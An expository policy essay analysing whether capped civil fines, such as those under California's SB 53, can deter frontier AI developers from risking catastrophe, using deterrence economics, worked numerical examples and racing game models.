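# Whether capped fines can deter AI developers from risking an unrecoverable catastrophe

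## What a capped penalty is, and why a catastrophe strains it

A civil penalty is money that a regulator or court orders an offender to pay to the state, without a criminal conviction. Governments use such penalties to enforce rules on pollution, securities trading and consumer protection. Some have begun to apply them to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, though each law defines these companies differently. Almost every civil penalty is capped. The statute usually sets a maximum, and in any case a company cannot pay more than it has.

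These ceilings cause little trouble for most offences, but they may do harm when a rule exists to prevent a disaster that would destroy the offending company and leave nobody to sue it. People inside the AI industry take that possibility seriously. The law professor Weil notes in *Your AI Breaks It?* that the chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts, cited in Friedman's *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025), the median respondent put the chance of an extinction-level event caused by AI at 5 percent. Managers who share that estimate may still press on if the rewards look large enough, and a penalty clause is one way to try to outweigh those rewards.

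### Penalties, damages, criminal fines and orders to stop

*Guidance Note 2* (2014), written by a committee of the Parliament of Australia for people preparing bills, describes civil penalty provisions as prohibitions on particular conduct, backed by a payment that a court can enforce. Nobody goes to prison under them, and in exchange the state has to prove only that the breach probably happened (the "balance of probabilities"), rather than prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt as in a criminal case.

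A criminal fine also goes to the state, but it follows a conviction, and the accused has protections that a civil defendant may lack, such as the presumption of innocence and the rule against being tried twice for the same offence. Under the human rights law that the Parliament of Australia committee applies, a penalty that a statute calls civil may still count as criminal if it is meant to punish or deter and applies to the public at large, or if the sum is substantial. The Wisconsin Legislature similarly warns drafters that American courts have not always found it clear whether a sanction amounts to punishment. A civil penalty large enough to deter a very large company could therefore be treated as criminal, although the Australian committee thought this was less likely for large sums in the corporate setting.

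Damages go to the victim and are normally meant to restore what the victim lost. The victim has to bring the case and trace the injury back to the defendant. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) expect that tracing to be hard where a developer, a model and several other companies all contributed to the harm. American courts sometimes add punitive damages, an extra sum on top of compensation. These come closest to a civil penalty in purpose, though a private plaintiff still has to win them. An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it, so a company cannot comply by paying.

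For catastrophes, the most important difference between damages and civil penalties is timing. Damages are harm-triggered, meaning they are owed only once somebody has suffered harm. A civil penalty can be conduct-triggered, meaning the offender owes it for taking a forbidden risk, whether or not anything goes wrong. For example, a city can fine a hotel for having no sprinklers even if there has been no fire. Similarly, under California's main law on frontier AI, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually known as SB 53, a large developer that departs from its own published safety framework faces a penalty even if the departure hurt nobody.

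### The two caps

SB 53 also sets a statutory cap, the highest penalty that a law allows. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), the penalty depends on how severe the violation was and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. A court that found three violations could order at most $3 million, whatever the developer had earned by committing them. Legislatures can also set a cap as a sum for each day of the offence or as a share of revenue or cost. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* contrasts the flat $1 million with an earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, which tied its penalties to the cost of a developer's computing.

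The firm-value cap applies without legislation. The standard account, *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986), describes an injurer who has $30,000 and could cause an accident costing $100,000. The injurer will treat the accident as if it cost $30,000, since that is all anyone can take. The paper's corporate example is an electric utility with assets of $100 million that is deciding whether to build a nuclear plant. An accident could do billions of dollars of damage, but the utility can lose only its $100 million, so it may build a plant that it would have rejected had it faced the whole loss. It may also spend too little on safety once the plant is built.

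A company's penalty is capped at what the company owns because of limited liability, the rule that shareholders do not owe a company's debts. If a court orders a company worth $100 million to pay $1 billion, $900 million goes unpaid, even if the shareholders could cover it. Abolishing the rule would only raise the cap to the shareholders' combined wealth. A business group can lower the cap by placing its riskiest work in a subsidiary that owns very little, though courts occasionally "pierce the corporate veil" and make a shareholder or parent company pay.

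A person or company is judgment-proof if they cannot pay for all the harm they may cause, and so have no financial reason to care about harm beyond what they can pay for. Lawyers sometimes reserve the term for people with no assets, but Shavell used it for anyone who would be unable to pay the full amount, which can include a very rich company. For scale, Friedman gives estimates of $125 billion for the damage from Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion for the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States. The largest technology groups might survive a bill the size of Katrina's, but no company could pay one the size of the pandemic's.

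Economists tend to treat the two caps as a single problem. In *Judgment Proofness Under Four Different Precaution Technologies*, Dari Mattiacci and de Geest (2003) group limited assets, corporate limited liability and legal ceilings on damages together, because each limits what an injurer pays for an accident. They found that the effect of the limit depends on the kind of precaution. If a precaution makes an accident less likely but no smaller, the injurer takes too little of it. If a precaution only makes the accident smaller, the injurer either takes proper care, which keeps the damage below the limit, or spends nothing, because it pays the same amount for any damage above the limit. This result is troubling for AI, where some safeguards serve to contain a failure once it has begun.

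The two caps are still quite different for someone drafting a law. A legislature can raise a statutory maximum that it finds too low, but it can't change how much a company is worth, so it has to get the rest of the money from elsewhere, such as an insurer, or do without it.

### Harm the firm can pay for, harm that ruins it, and harm nobody survives to judge

How much the caps weaken deterrence depends on the size of the harm. If a criminal uses a poorly guarded model to write a computer worm that does several million dollars of damage, the victims can sue and the developer can pay, so ordinary liability gives the developer a reason to take care. The same is true of much of what legislation calls catastrophic. Under SB 53, a "catastrophic risk" begins at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage, and a large developer could pay damages of that size.

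Weil gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. He expects the compensation to bankrupt the developer and exhaust any insurance it could plausibly have bought. (Even at $1 million for each death, the total would be $1 trillion.) The victims' families could still bring claims, but they would have to divide whatever the company had left. A civil penalty would add nothing, because the company would have no money left to pay it. The prospect of bankruptcy does give the developer some reason for caution beforehand, but no financial reason to prefer a disaster that kills one million people to one that kills ten million.

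An unrecoverable catastrophe is harm so great that no court, victim or defendant remains able to settle it. Human extinction is the extreme case, though Weil points out that a much smaller disaster could stop the legal system from functioning. A penalty triggered by such harm could not be collected, so raising its maximum does not help. When injurers sometimes escape liability, economists' standard solution is to increase the award. If victims manage to sue only one time in four, the court multiplies the award by four, so that the injurer pays for the full harm on average. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest distinguish this "disappearing defendant" problem from judgment-proofness because the multiplier can solve it. The multiplier fails for an unrecoverable catastrophe because the chance of a successful suit is zero.

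In an unrecoverable catastrophe, the developer's shareholders would lose their investment and its staff quite possibly their lives. They would suffer these losses regardless of the law, so the penalty clause gives them no additional reason for caution.

A conduct-triggered penalty avoids this failure because it punishes taking the risk, so the regulator can collect it while the company is solvent and the courts are open. The two caps still apply, however, and whether they are too low depends on what the penalty is for.

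### Unprofitable, or fully paid for

A penalty can aim to make the forbidden conduct unprofitable or to make the offender bear the full cost that the conduct imposes on society. In an example from Polinsky and Shavell's *Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim* (1993), someone skips a $1,000 precaution and causes $10,000 of harm. A penalty slightly above $1,000 makes skipping the precaution unprofitable, but the penalty must be $10,000 to make the offender bear the full social cost.

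Cooter (1999), in *Punitive Damages, Social Norms, and Economic Analysis*, argues that the right sum depends on whether the law permits the conduct or forbids it. If the law permits an activity on condition that the injurer pays for the consequences, the sum should equal the victim's loss, which leaves the injurer free to decide whether the activity is worth it. For a forbidden activity, the sum should exceed the injurer's gain, because the aim is to stop anyone from doing it. Perry and Kantorowicz-Reznichenko, in *Income-Dependent Punitive Damages*, call these aims "optimal" and "absolute" deterrence, and trace the latter to a 1960s English judgment in which Lord Devlin wanted to teach wrongdoers that "tort does not pay".

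Much of the dispute about capped fines comes from people having different aims in mind. One aim is to make developers pay for the harm they risk, and any fine a company could pay is tiny compared with a $16 trillion pandemic. Another is to make the fine exceed what the developer gained by skipping a test, which a smaller fine could do. Even the first aim does not always require the full $16 trillion, because the expected harm from taking a risk is the harm multiplied by its probability. For a one-in-ten-thousand chance of such a pandemic, the expected harm is $1.6 billion, which a large company could pay in advance. For a 5 percent chance, it is $800 billion, which hardly any company could pay. The same calculation cannot be done for extinction, because there is no agreed price for it.

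Where no money could make good a loss, Cooter sets liability by working backwards from the precaution that society expects. If people should spend $100 to reduce the chance of a child's death by one in ten thousand, then liability of $1 million ($100 divided by 0.0001) is just enough to make them spend it. By the same calculation, if a developer ought to spend $100 million to reduce the chance of a catastrophe by one in ten thousand, liability imposed only after the catastrophe would have to reach $1 trillion. A penalty imposed before any catastrophe, for failing to spend the money, would need to be only a little over $100 million if the regulator was sure to notice the failure.

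Basing the penalty on the offender's gain also has a weakness, which is that even a slight underestimate of the gain leaves the offense profitable. Polinsky and Shavell point out that if a court estimates a $1,000 gain at $950 and sets the penalty at that amount, the offender still commits the offense and keeps $50, whether the harm is $2,000 or $200,000. For this reason they prefer penalties based on harm, since a court that mismeasures a very large harm will still set a penalty well above the gain. The firm-value cap removes that safety margin when the harm is a catastrophe. A drafter can restore some of that margin by setting the penalty far above the best estimate of the gain, if the statutory maximum allows it and the company can pay.

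Opinions on what to do fall into roughly four groups. Some think capped fines can suffice if they are well designed. They can cite *Public Enforcement of Law*, in which Polinsky and Shavell (1998) show that people will obey a safety rule once the expected fine exceeds the cost of obeying, even if the fine is less than the harm. Others want developers to pay much more, or much earlier: Weil would have courts award punitive damages after near misses, and Friedman would make rival developers cover whatever the responsible one cannot. A third group doubts that money is enough and would back fines with the loss of a licence or personal punishment. Shavell's remark that the fear of prison may move people who have too little to lose in assets supports this approach. The fourth group thinks that no penalty can reliably prevent a mistake that can happen only once, and that the law should prohibit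 the dangerous work.

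## Working out whether a fine outweighs the gain

Suppose a developer with no rivals is deciding whether to skip a legally required safety test. Skipping it would save money and bring in revenue sooner, but might lead to a fine and might cause a catastrophe. To judge whether the fine is high enough, someone drafting the law has to compare these outcomes from the developer's point of view.

### The deterrence condition

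The usual way of making the comparison comes from Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968), an economics article that treats breaking the law as a choice like any other. People commit an offence if they expect to do better from it than from some other use of their time and money. Becker writes the offender's expected utility, or expected satisfaction, as

*EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)*

where Y is the income from the offence, f is the punishment expressed in money, p is the probability of conviction and U converts money into satisfaction. For an offender who cares only about the average result, whom economists call risk-neutral, this reduces to Y − pf. The offence stops being worthwhile once p × f is at least as large as what the offender gains by it. The idea is much older than the formula. Becker cites Jeremy Bentham's rule that the evil of a punishment must "exceed the advantage of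 the offense".

Becker did not formally consider upper limits on fines, as Polinsky and Shavell (2005) point out in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*. They add the restriction that a fine cannot exceed the offender's wealth. For an AI developer, the deterrence condition is then

*q × min(F, A) ≥ G*

Here F is the fine, A is what the company is worth, and min(F, A) is the smaller of the two. The letter q stands for the probability that the state imposes the fine and collects it. The left-hand side as a whole is the expected penalty. On the right, G is the racing gain, meaning what the developer expects to earn by skipping or shortening a precaution, minus its own expected losses. (A developer can have a racing gain without being in a race, though rivals may make it larger.)

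Detection is only one part of q, because a regulator must also prove the breach and collect the money while the company still exists to pay it and a court still exists to enforce the order. If each of these three steps succeeds 80 percent of the time, q is only about 51 percent. A higher fine can make up for a low q, but only until the fine reaches A.

For deterrence, A should be the company's market value and not just its cash, because owners who lose the company also lose its future profits. Deterrence depends on what the owners would lose, even if the state would recover much less, for instance because the engineers leave and the business collapses.

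### Why the threat of paying for the harm falls short

Shavell analysed what happens when the law relies on liability for harm instead. In his model, an injurer spends x on care, which lowers the probability of an accident, p(x). If an accident would do harm ℓ, the best x for society minimises x + p(x)ℓ. A risk-neutral injurer whose assets, y, are smaller than ℓ will minimise x + p(x)y. Each dollar spent on care saves this injurer less than it saves society, so the injurer spends too little. Shavell proves that injurers take no care if their assets are below some low threshold, and that above it care increases with assets.

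Suppose the injurer with $30,000 who could cause a $100,000 accident can halve the chance of it, from 10 percent to 5 percent, by spending $2,500. The precaution would save society $5,000 on average but would save the injurer only $1,500 (5 percent of $30,000). That is less than the precaution costs, so the injurer does not buy it.

The shortfall is smaller under a negligence rule, which makes injurers pay only if they failed to take proper care. If the $2,500 precaution counts as proper care, buying it removes the injurer's entire expected liability of $3,000 (10 percent of $30,000), so the injurer buys it. Shavell finds that a negligence rule can therefore lead injurers to take proper care even when their assets are worth less than the harm they could cause. A conduct-triggered fine has the same advantage, because a developer that runs the required test owes nothing.

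*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) reviews one exception to the general pattern. A company that expects an accident to take everything it owns may find safety cheap, because it would otherwise lose the money it spends on safety in the accident. The economist T. Randolph Beard showed that this can partly offset the usual lack of care. But the effect weakens as the accident becomes less likely, so it helps little against rare catastrophes.

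### A worked example

Using invented figures, suppose that skipping the test earns the developer $25 billion. It also creates a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe that does $10 trillion of harm and destroys the developer, which is worth $500 billion.

The expected harm is 1 percent of $10 trillion, or $100 billion. This is four times what the developer earns, so the law is right to require the test. But the developer counts only its own expected loss, which is 1 percent of $500 billion, or $5 billion. That is less than the $20 billion it gains by racing, so it skips the test.

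If a statute made the developer liable for all the harm, the $10 trillion bill would come only after the catastrophe, when the company had already lost its $500 billion. It cannot lose that money twice, so its expected loss would remain $5 billion and it would still skip the test. The result would be the same if the company survived the catastrophe and a court took everything it had. Liability would outweigh the $25 billion gain only if the company were worth more than $2.5 trillion.

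The state can collect a conduct-triggered fine, by contrast, in the 99 percent of cases where no catastrophe happens. If q is 50 percent, the fine has to be at least $40 billion, since half of $40 billion equals the racing gain. The company can pay that, as it is 8 percent of its value. (In a fuller calculation, the catastrophe also wipes out the extra $25 billion, and a company that has paid a fine has less left to lose. The answer is then $39.9 billion.)

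With a cap of $1 million, the expected penalty is $500,000, while the gain from racing is $20 billion. The cap would have to be 40,000 times higher to deter this developer.

The fine has to rise as q falls:

| Probability that the state imposes and collects the fine (q) | Smallest fine that deters | Can the company pay? |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $20 billion | Yes |
| 50% | $40 billion | Yes |
| 20% | $100 billion | Yes |
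| 10% | $200 billion | Yes |
| 4% | $500 billion | Only by giving up everything |
| 2% | $1 trillion | No |

If the chance of detection is below 4 percent, no fine the company can pay is enough. This minimum is G divided by A, or $20 billion divided by $500 billion. For comparison, Polinsky and Shavell cite American figures from the 1990s in which police made arrests for 13.8 percent of burglaries and the tax authority audited 1.7 percent of individual returns. At the audit rate, the fine would have to be almost $1.2 trillion. A regulator with only a few frontier developers to watch could probably do better than a tax office with millions of taxpayers, but outsiders may struggle to notice when a company quietly skips a test.

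In theory, a legislature can save on inspectors by setting an enormous fine. Polinsky and Shavell show that this is the cheapest policy when offenders are risk-neutral, because a high fine that the state rarely imposes can deter them as much as a low fine that it often imposes. In practice, q may fall as F rises. Becker notes that judges and juries may hesitate to convict when the punishment is very severe, and offenders facing a huge fine have more reason to hide what they did. If raising the fine from $40 billion to $400 billion cut q from 50 percent to 5 percent, the expected penalty would still be $20 billion.

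A fine's deterrent effect also depends on attitudes to risk. In data on seven serious crimes in the United States, the probability of conviction usually affected the number of offences more than the length of the sentence did. Becker shows that people who like taking risks would respond this way. Those crimes are very different from corporate safety decisions, but if the people who run AI companies also like taking risks, doubling the chance of a fine would deter them more than doubling the fine.

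Under the standard theory, the state should also tolerate some offences. Polinsky and Shavell explain that preventing the last few costs money, and the people who commit them gain almost as much as the harm they do, so little is lost by allowing them. That reasoning doesn't apply to the developer here, whose decision costs society $75 billion more than it earns. Spending more on inspection could easily be worthwhile. Raising q from 3 percent to 10 percent, for instance, would make a $200 billion fine sufficient where no fine worked before.

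### Why the size of the harm drops out

The deterrence condition doesn't include the harm to other people. To prevent the conduct, a fine has to exceed the developer's gain, and it can do so even when the harm is unlimited. If the catastrophe did $1,000 trillion of harm instead of $10 trillion, the developer's own expected loss would still be $5 billion, and a $40 billion fine would still deter the developer. The same would be true if the catastrophe were human extinction.

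This appears to conflict with Becker, who argues that fines alone are not enough when the harm exceeds what the offender owns. But he usually aimed to make offenders pay for the harm. He accepts that when an offence always does more harm than good, and catching offenders costs nothing, the best policy is to set the punishment high enough to stop it altogether. That describes the situation of a drafter who has already decided that nobody should skip the test, except that catching offenders does cost something.

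A conduct-triggered fine could even make the developer pay, on average, the expected harm, which is $100 billion in this example. With q at 50 percent, that would take a fine of $200 billion, which the company could pay.

The drafter also doesn't need to know exactly how likely the catastrophe is. At a probability of 5 percent, the developer's own expected loss would be $25 billion, which cancels out what it earns by skipping the test, so it would run the test without any fine. At a probability below 0.25 percent, the expected harm would be less than $25 billion, and skipping the test could be worth the risk to society, at least if the harm could not exceed $10 trillion. The law is needed for the probabilities in between. A fine of $50 billion with q at 50 percent would be enough for all of them, because the racing gain can never exceed the $25 billion that the developer earns.

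The drafter does need a reasonable estimate of that $25 billion, since a fine based on too low an estimate leaves the offence profitable. In their earlier paper on harm and gain, Polinsky and Shavell calculated the effect of such mistakes for a hypothetical million people whose gains from an offence, and the harm they would do, each ranged from $1 to $100. When courts misjudged both figures by at most $1, penalties equal to the estimated gain lost 32 percent of the benefit of perfect enforcement, while penalties equal to the estimated harm lost less than 1 percent. In the AI example, the drafter can set the fine well above the minimum. A fine of $200 billion would still deter the developer if its racing gain turned out to be $100 billion, five times the estimate.

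### When the gain is as large as the company

Most of that margin exists because the developer is worth 25 times what it would gain by racing. If the gain were $400 billion and the company were still worth $500 billion, the state would have to impose and collect the maximum fine for 80 percent of breaches to deter it. If the gain exceeds what the company can lose, no fine is enough, even if the regulator catches every breach. This could happen with a young company whose whole future depends on one product.

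It matters whether the state can take the gain as well as the company's existing assets. Polinsky and Shavell assume for simplicity that it cannot, though they say the assumption would not fit many cases. Suppose a company worth $500 billion stands to gain another $500 billion. If a court cannot take the gain, q has to be 100 percent. If it can, the company has $1 trillion at stake and q only has to be about 50 percent. A court can easily take money in a bank account, but would find it harder to take a technical lead or money the company has already paid out to shareholders.

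A drafter could look for this problem in the company's share price or the terms on which it raises money. If news of a few months' delay would wipe out most of the company's value, the gain from skipping a test that causes such a delay is close to what the whole company is worth, and a fine is probably the wrong tool to rely on.

### Managers who doubt the danger, or doubt the fine

Some managers do not believe that their product could cause a catastrophe, or give the possibility little thought. Trout cites behavioural economics research finding that people buy too little insurance against unlikely disasters. He adds that overconfidence is common in a young industry with many venture-funded start-ups.

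Disbelief in the danger undermines harm-triggered liability, because people who think a catastrophe will never happen don't expect to pay for one. It weakens a conduct-triggered fine much less. If the managers in the example put the chance of catastrophe at zero, they ignore the company's own expected loss of $5 billion, and the gain they see from racing rises from $20 billion to $25 billion. The fine needed to deter them then rises from $40 billion to $50 billion.

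A conduct-triggered fine is more vulnerable to managers who underestimate the chance of having to pay it. If they think q is 5 percent when it is really 50 percent, only a fine of $400 billion will deter them. They may also overestimate what they would earn by releasing early. If they expect $60 billion, their racing gain is $55 billion and, with q at 50 percent, the fine has to be $110 billion, whether or not they actually earn that much.

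Delay weakens the fine in a similar way. Suppose the company earns its money now but expects to pay the fine in five years, after appeals, and discounts future costs by 10 percent a year. The fine would then have to be about $64 billion to deter as much as a $40 billion fine paid immediately. The legislature could correct for this by charging interest from the date of the breach.

Companies' responses to enforcement would help reveal these mistakes. If breaches became rarer after the first large fine, or after the regulator hired more inspectors, while the maximum fine stayed the same, managers had probably been underestimating q. If breaches continued even though everyone expected the regulator to find them, the fine would be too low to outweigh the gain managers expected. A regulator could demand to see internal forecasts, which would help show whether managers had overestimated that gain.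 Managers may also gain personally from an early release while the company pays the fine, which is one reason some people would punish executives directly.

### Investors who can lose only their stake

The example treats the company's $500 billion as if it all belonged to the people making the decision. If the company instead owed lenders $300 billion, its shareholders would have $200 billion. A $500 billion fine would cost them no more than a $200 billion one, and the lenders would bear the rest. The shareholders would also lose less in a catastrophe, since 1 percent of their $200 billion is only $2 billion. Their racing gain would therefore be $23 billion, and the lowest detection rate at which any fine works would rise from 4 percent to 11.5 percent.

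A moderate fine still works fairly well in this case. With q at 50 percent, the fine has to be $46 billion instead of $40 billion, and the shareholders' stake still covers it. Heavy borrowing against the company's assets or large dividend payments shortly before a risky release would be warning signs.

The government's reluctance to ruin a company may lower the cap further. Trout points out that governments cannot credibly promise never to rescue an industry they regard as critical. A government that would rescue a developer might also hesitate to bankrupt it with a fine. If managers believed the government would never take more than a fifth of the company's value, the most they would expect to pay in the example is $100 billion, and the minimum q would be 20 percent. They would still believe a threat to fine the company $40 billion, but not $400 billion. A history of settlements far below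 the legal maximum would suggest that companies were right to expect leniency.

### Companies close to bankruptcy

A company about to fail has very little to lose. Suppose a developer will run out of money in six months unless it releases its model, and it can release in time only by skipping the test. Its owners get nothing if it obeys the law, but it earns $25 billion if it skips the test. Even if the regulator has a 50 percent chance of catching the company and takes everything when it does, the owners have an expected gain of $12.5 billion. If the chance is 90 percent, the expected gain is $2.5 billion. No fine will deter the owners unless the regulator is certain to catch the company.

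The q needed for deterrence falls only slowly as the company's value rises. If the same developer would still be worth $5 billion after obeying the law, even a fine that took both that sum and the $25 billion would deter it only if q were at least about 83 percent.

However, financial trouble does not always make companies reckless. Trout describes a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which a company's owners lose its future profits as well as its current assets if it becomes insolvent. If the main threat to the company is a large liability bill, it may take even more care than a financially secure company, because an accident would end the business. If the main threat is poor profits, spending on safety makes bankruptcy more likely, and the company takes even less care than would be expected from its low assets alone.

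Evans and Gilpatric assume that a company's profits will most likely fall near some middle value. They acknowledge that this assumption may not fit a company launching a major new product that could either succeed or fail outright. An AI developer betting on its next model could well be such a company. Trout notes that in this case a company's care may rise and fall as its assets increase, although a company that mainly fears poor profits still tends to have less reason to be cautious than one that mainly fears liability.

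A regulator could watch for this by asking how many months of spending a developer's reserves would cover and when its debts fall due. If the developer cut safety testing but kept spending on its next release, that would be a sign that it had begun to gamble. Raising the maximum fine at that point would not help, because the company could not pay it. The state would need to have secured the money earlier, for example through a bond that the company deposits with a third party and forfeits if it breaks the rules.

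## How a race between developers changes the calculation

The developer in the last example had no rivals, so it could keep its own $500 billion safe by holding back instead of skipping the test. Now suppose a competitor will release an equally dangerous system if the developer waits. The developer then faces the same 1 percent chance of losing everything whatever it does, so its expected loss of $5 billion no longer gives it a reason to wait. Its gain from racing is then the full $25 billion, as it was for managers who ignore the danger, and the fine has to be $50 billion instead of $40 billion. That gain may also be larger in a race, because a developer that comes second can lose customers and investors for good.

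### A catastrophe that both racers share

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, works this out for two players racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do nearly all the cognitive work that people do. He mainly has the United States and China in mind, but the algebra is the same for two companies. The player who deploys first is the leader and the other is the follower. Deploying costs the leader an investment, I. With probability π the system is safe and worth V, and the follower gets a share S of that value. With probability 1 − π the system is unsafe, and each player suffers a loss of D, which stands for ruin. The expected payoffs are

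*Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I*

*Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D*

The follower suffers the same ruin as the leader without having deployed anything, so (1 − π)D appears in both payoffs. The term therefore cancels when a player compares leading with following, which Tan calls the cancellation effect. If the winner takes everything (S = 0), leading is better whenever V exceeds I/π, however large D is.

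Suppose I is 100, D is 1,000 and π is 0.9. A racer deploys once the system is worth 111 (100 divided by 0.9). A lone actor can avoid ruin by not deploying, so it also counts its own expected loss from ruin, which is 100, and waits until the system is worth 222. A social planner counts both players' expected losses from ruin and waits until the system is worth 333.

Tan calls the range from 111 to 222 the "suicide region", where players deploy even though they expect to lose. If the system is worth 150, the leader expects to lose 65 (a prize worth 135 on average, minus 100 for the investment and 100 for the expected ruin). But the follower expects to lose 100, so a player who is sure that its rival will deploy prefers to go first. A worse catastrophe widens the region. If D doubles to 2,000, the lone actor waits until the system is worth 333 and the planner until it is worth 556, while the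 racer still deploys at 111.

Nuclear deterrence differs from the AGI race because a country that doesn't strike first can expect to survive. The cost of nuclear war therefore counts only against striking first, and a higher cost makes a first strike less attractive. A developer that waits has no such safety, because a rival could still cause a catastrophe. For the same reason, Tan doubts that a "warning shot", a smaller disaster that alerted everyone to the danger, would slow the race unless governments responded by changing the payoffs.

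### What a penalty adds

A penalty that only the leader pays does not cancel out when a developer compares leading with following, because the follower doesn't pay it. Tan proposes that developers put money in an escrow account or a catastrophe bond before they deploy. In his formula, the leader loses this money only if the system proves unsafe, so a racer discounts it by 90 percent. To make the racer wait until 333, as the planner would, the sum has to be 2D, or 2,000, where D is the cost of global ruin. Tan accepts that nobody could post that much, and he treats the figure as a direction for regulators to move in.

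His text, however, describes a different scheme from his formula. In the text, a player who deploys without an independent safety certificate forfeits the money whether or not anything goes wrong, which makes the penalty conduct-triggered. A racer would not discount a forfeiture that is certain. The calculation that follows is not Tan's, though it needs only one change to his equations. If K is the sum forfeited, the leader's payoff falls by the whole of K, and with S at zero the racer's threshold becomes

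*V = (I + K) / π*

This equals the planner's threshold when K is 2(1 − π)D, which is 200 instead of 2,000.

A capped fine raises the racer's threshold much more if the leader pays it for any uncertified deployment than if the leader pays it only when the system proves unsafe. If the statute caps the penalty at 50, fining only unsafe systems raises the threshold from 111 to 117. Fining every uncertified deployment raises it to 167, a quarter of the way from 111 to the planner's 333.

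The smaller figure is simply the expected harm to both players, like the $100 billion in the earlier dollar example.

To set K, though, the regulator has to estimate how dangerous the system is. If π is really 0.5, K should be 1,000. A penalty that depends on the outcome needs no such estimate, because a riskier developer is more likely to have to pay it. But it works only for disasters that leave somebody able to pay. Like any fine, K also has to double, to 400, if the regulator catches and proves only half of all uncertified deployments. The planner in this model counts only the two racers' losses. If bystanders would lose another 8,000, the expected harm is 1,000, so K has to be 1,000.

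A forfeiture of 200 does not amount to a ban, because the racer deploys and pays once the system is worth more than 333. To keep uncertified deployment unprofitable when the prize is worth 1,000, K has to be 800. A fixed cap therefore only delays deployment, and the length of the delay depends on how fast the prize grows. If the prize grows by half each year, a cap of 50 would hold the racer back for roughly a year. Tan assumes that π rises with research time, at a slowing rate. If it took four years of safety research to bring π to 0.9, then on his formula the chance of catastrophe would fall over that year from 10 percent to about 6 percent.

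### Developers who trust only themselves

The analysis so far assumes that both developers are equally safe. A developer that thinks its rival is careless has another reason to hurry, because it believes the world will be safer if it wins the race. Tan finds this reasoning in statements by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI.

Suppose a developer puts its own chance of building a safe system at 0.9 and its rival's at 0.8. It expects ruin to cost it 100 if it leads and 200 if it follows. Leading saves it 100, a sum that Tan calls the "saviour premium" and calculates as D multiplied by the difference between the two probabilities. In this example the premium exactly covers the investment of 100, so the developer would deploy a system of any value, however small. The forfeiture needed to make it wait until 333 rises from 200 to 300:

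| Certain forfeiture (K) | Deploys at, if it thinks the rival equally safe | Deploys at, if it thinks the rival less safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 111 | any value |
| 50 | 167 | 56 |
| 200 | 333 | 222 |
| 300 | 444 | 333 |

The premium grows with D, so the developer that fears catastrophe most is the hardest to deter. If D were 10,000, the premium would be 1,000, and a fine capped at 50 would make no difference.

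Two developers can each believe that the other is the careless one, though at most one of them is right. Independent testing might correct the mistake if both trusted the tester. A fine that also applies to the careless rival would help by making that rival less likely to deploy.

### Whether the rival will really go ahead

The ruin cancels completely only if the rival is certain to deploy. Let r be the probability that the rival deploys when the developer holds back. With a small extension of the same algebra, the racer's threshold becomes

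*V = (I + (1 − r)(1 − π)D) / π*

If r is 100 percent, this gives 111 as before. If r is 50 percent, it gives 167, so halving the chance that the rival goes ahead has the same effect as a certain forfeiture of 50. The size of the catastrophe, D, also matters again. With r at 90 percent and D at 10,000, the racer waits until 222.

A penalty that binds both developers can therefore take money from whoever deploys and also give each developer a reason to expect the other to wait. If a forfeiture of 50 also brought r down to 50 percent, the threshold would rise to 222, twice what it was without the law.

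When r is zero, a developer loses nothing by waiting, whereas it expects to lose 65 by deploying a system worth 150. So throughout the suicide region, a developer that was sure its rival would wait would prefer to wait too.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reach a similar conclusion from a different starting point in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for the research organisation RAND. In their model, two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one. The country that develops AGI first gets A and the other gets B. If either country accelerates, both lose c. A country that keeps to the baseline while the other accelerates has a probability x, below one half, of coming first. Accelerating alone therefore gains a country (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses it c.

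If the gain is larger than the shared cost c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither accelerated. If c is larger, they are in a coordination game, in which mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable. For example, if A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3, the gain is 16. The countries then race if c is 10, but if c is 30 they can hold back as long as each expects the other to do the same.

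The cancellation effect is also present in the RAND model, despite the apparent contradiction. If the other country is already accelerating, c applies whether or not a country accelerates, so it gains 16 by accelerating too, however large c is. Tan replies that Abraham and colleagues describe the choice before a race begins, while he describes a race in which the rival's acceleration is already the default. They therefore disagree about whether one developer's restraint can still influence another's.

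Abraham and colleagues do not include fines, but one can easily be added. With a shared cost of 10, an expected penalty of more than 6 makes restraint stable between countries or companies that trust each other to hold back. An expected penalty of more than 16 makes restraint the better choice even against a rival that is racing. A capped fine may therefore be large enough to keep restraint stable where that trust exists, but far too small to deter a developer whose rival is racing.

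In a version of the model with many rounds, AGI may arrive in any round, and countries also earn something from ordinary AI before it does. Restraint is easier to sustain if the next round is unlikely to be the last, because a country that abandons restraint can expect its rival to retaliate by accelerating permanently. The rival can retaliate only if it notices, so Abraham and colleagues emphasize verification.

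Other analyses also find that a large enough danger supports restraint. A forum post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), calculates that a 10 percent chance of catastrophe is enough to make a mutual pause stable if the catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, concludes that a race game could create conditions for cooperation if it includes existential risk that accumulates.

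Whether developers reach the better outcome depends on what they can observe. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that keep advancing until they choose to stop for good. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, neither goes past a definite point, as long as the danger eventually outweighs the profit from continuing. If each firm learns very slowly that the other has stopped, there are outcomes in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. The same is true if each firm strongly suspects that the other is a fanatic who will never stop.

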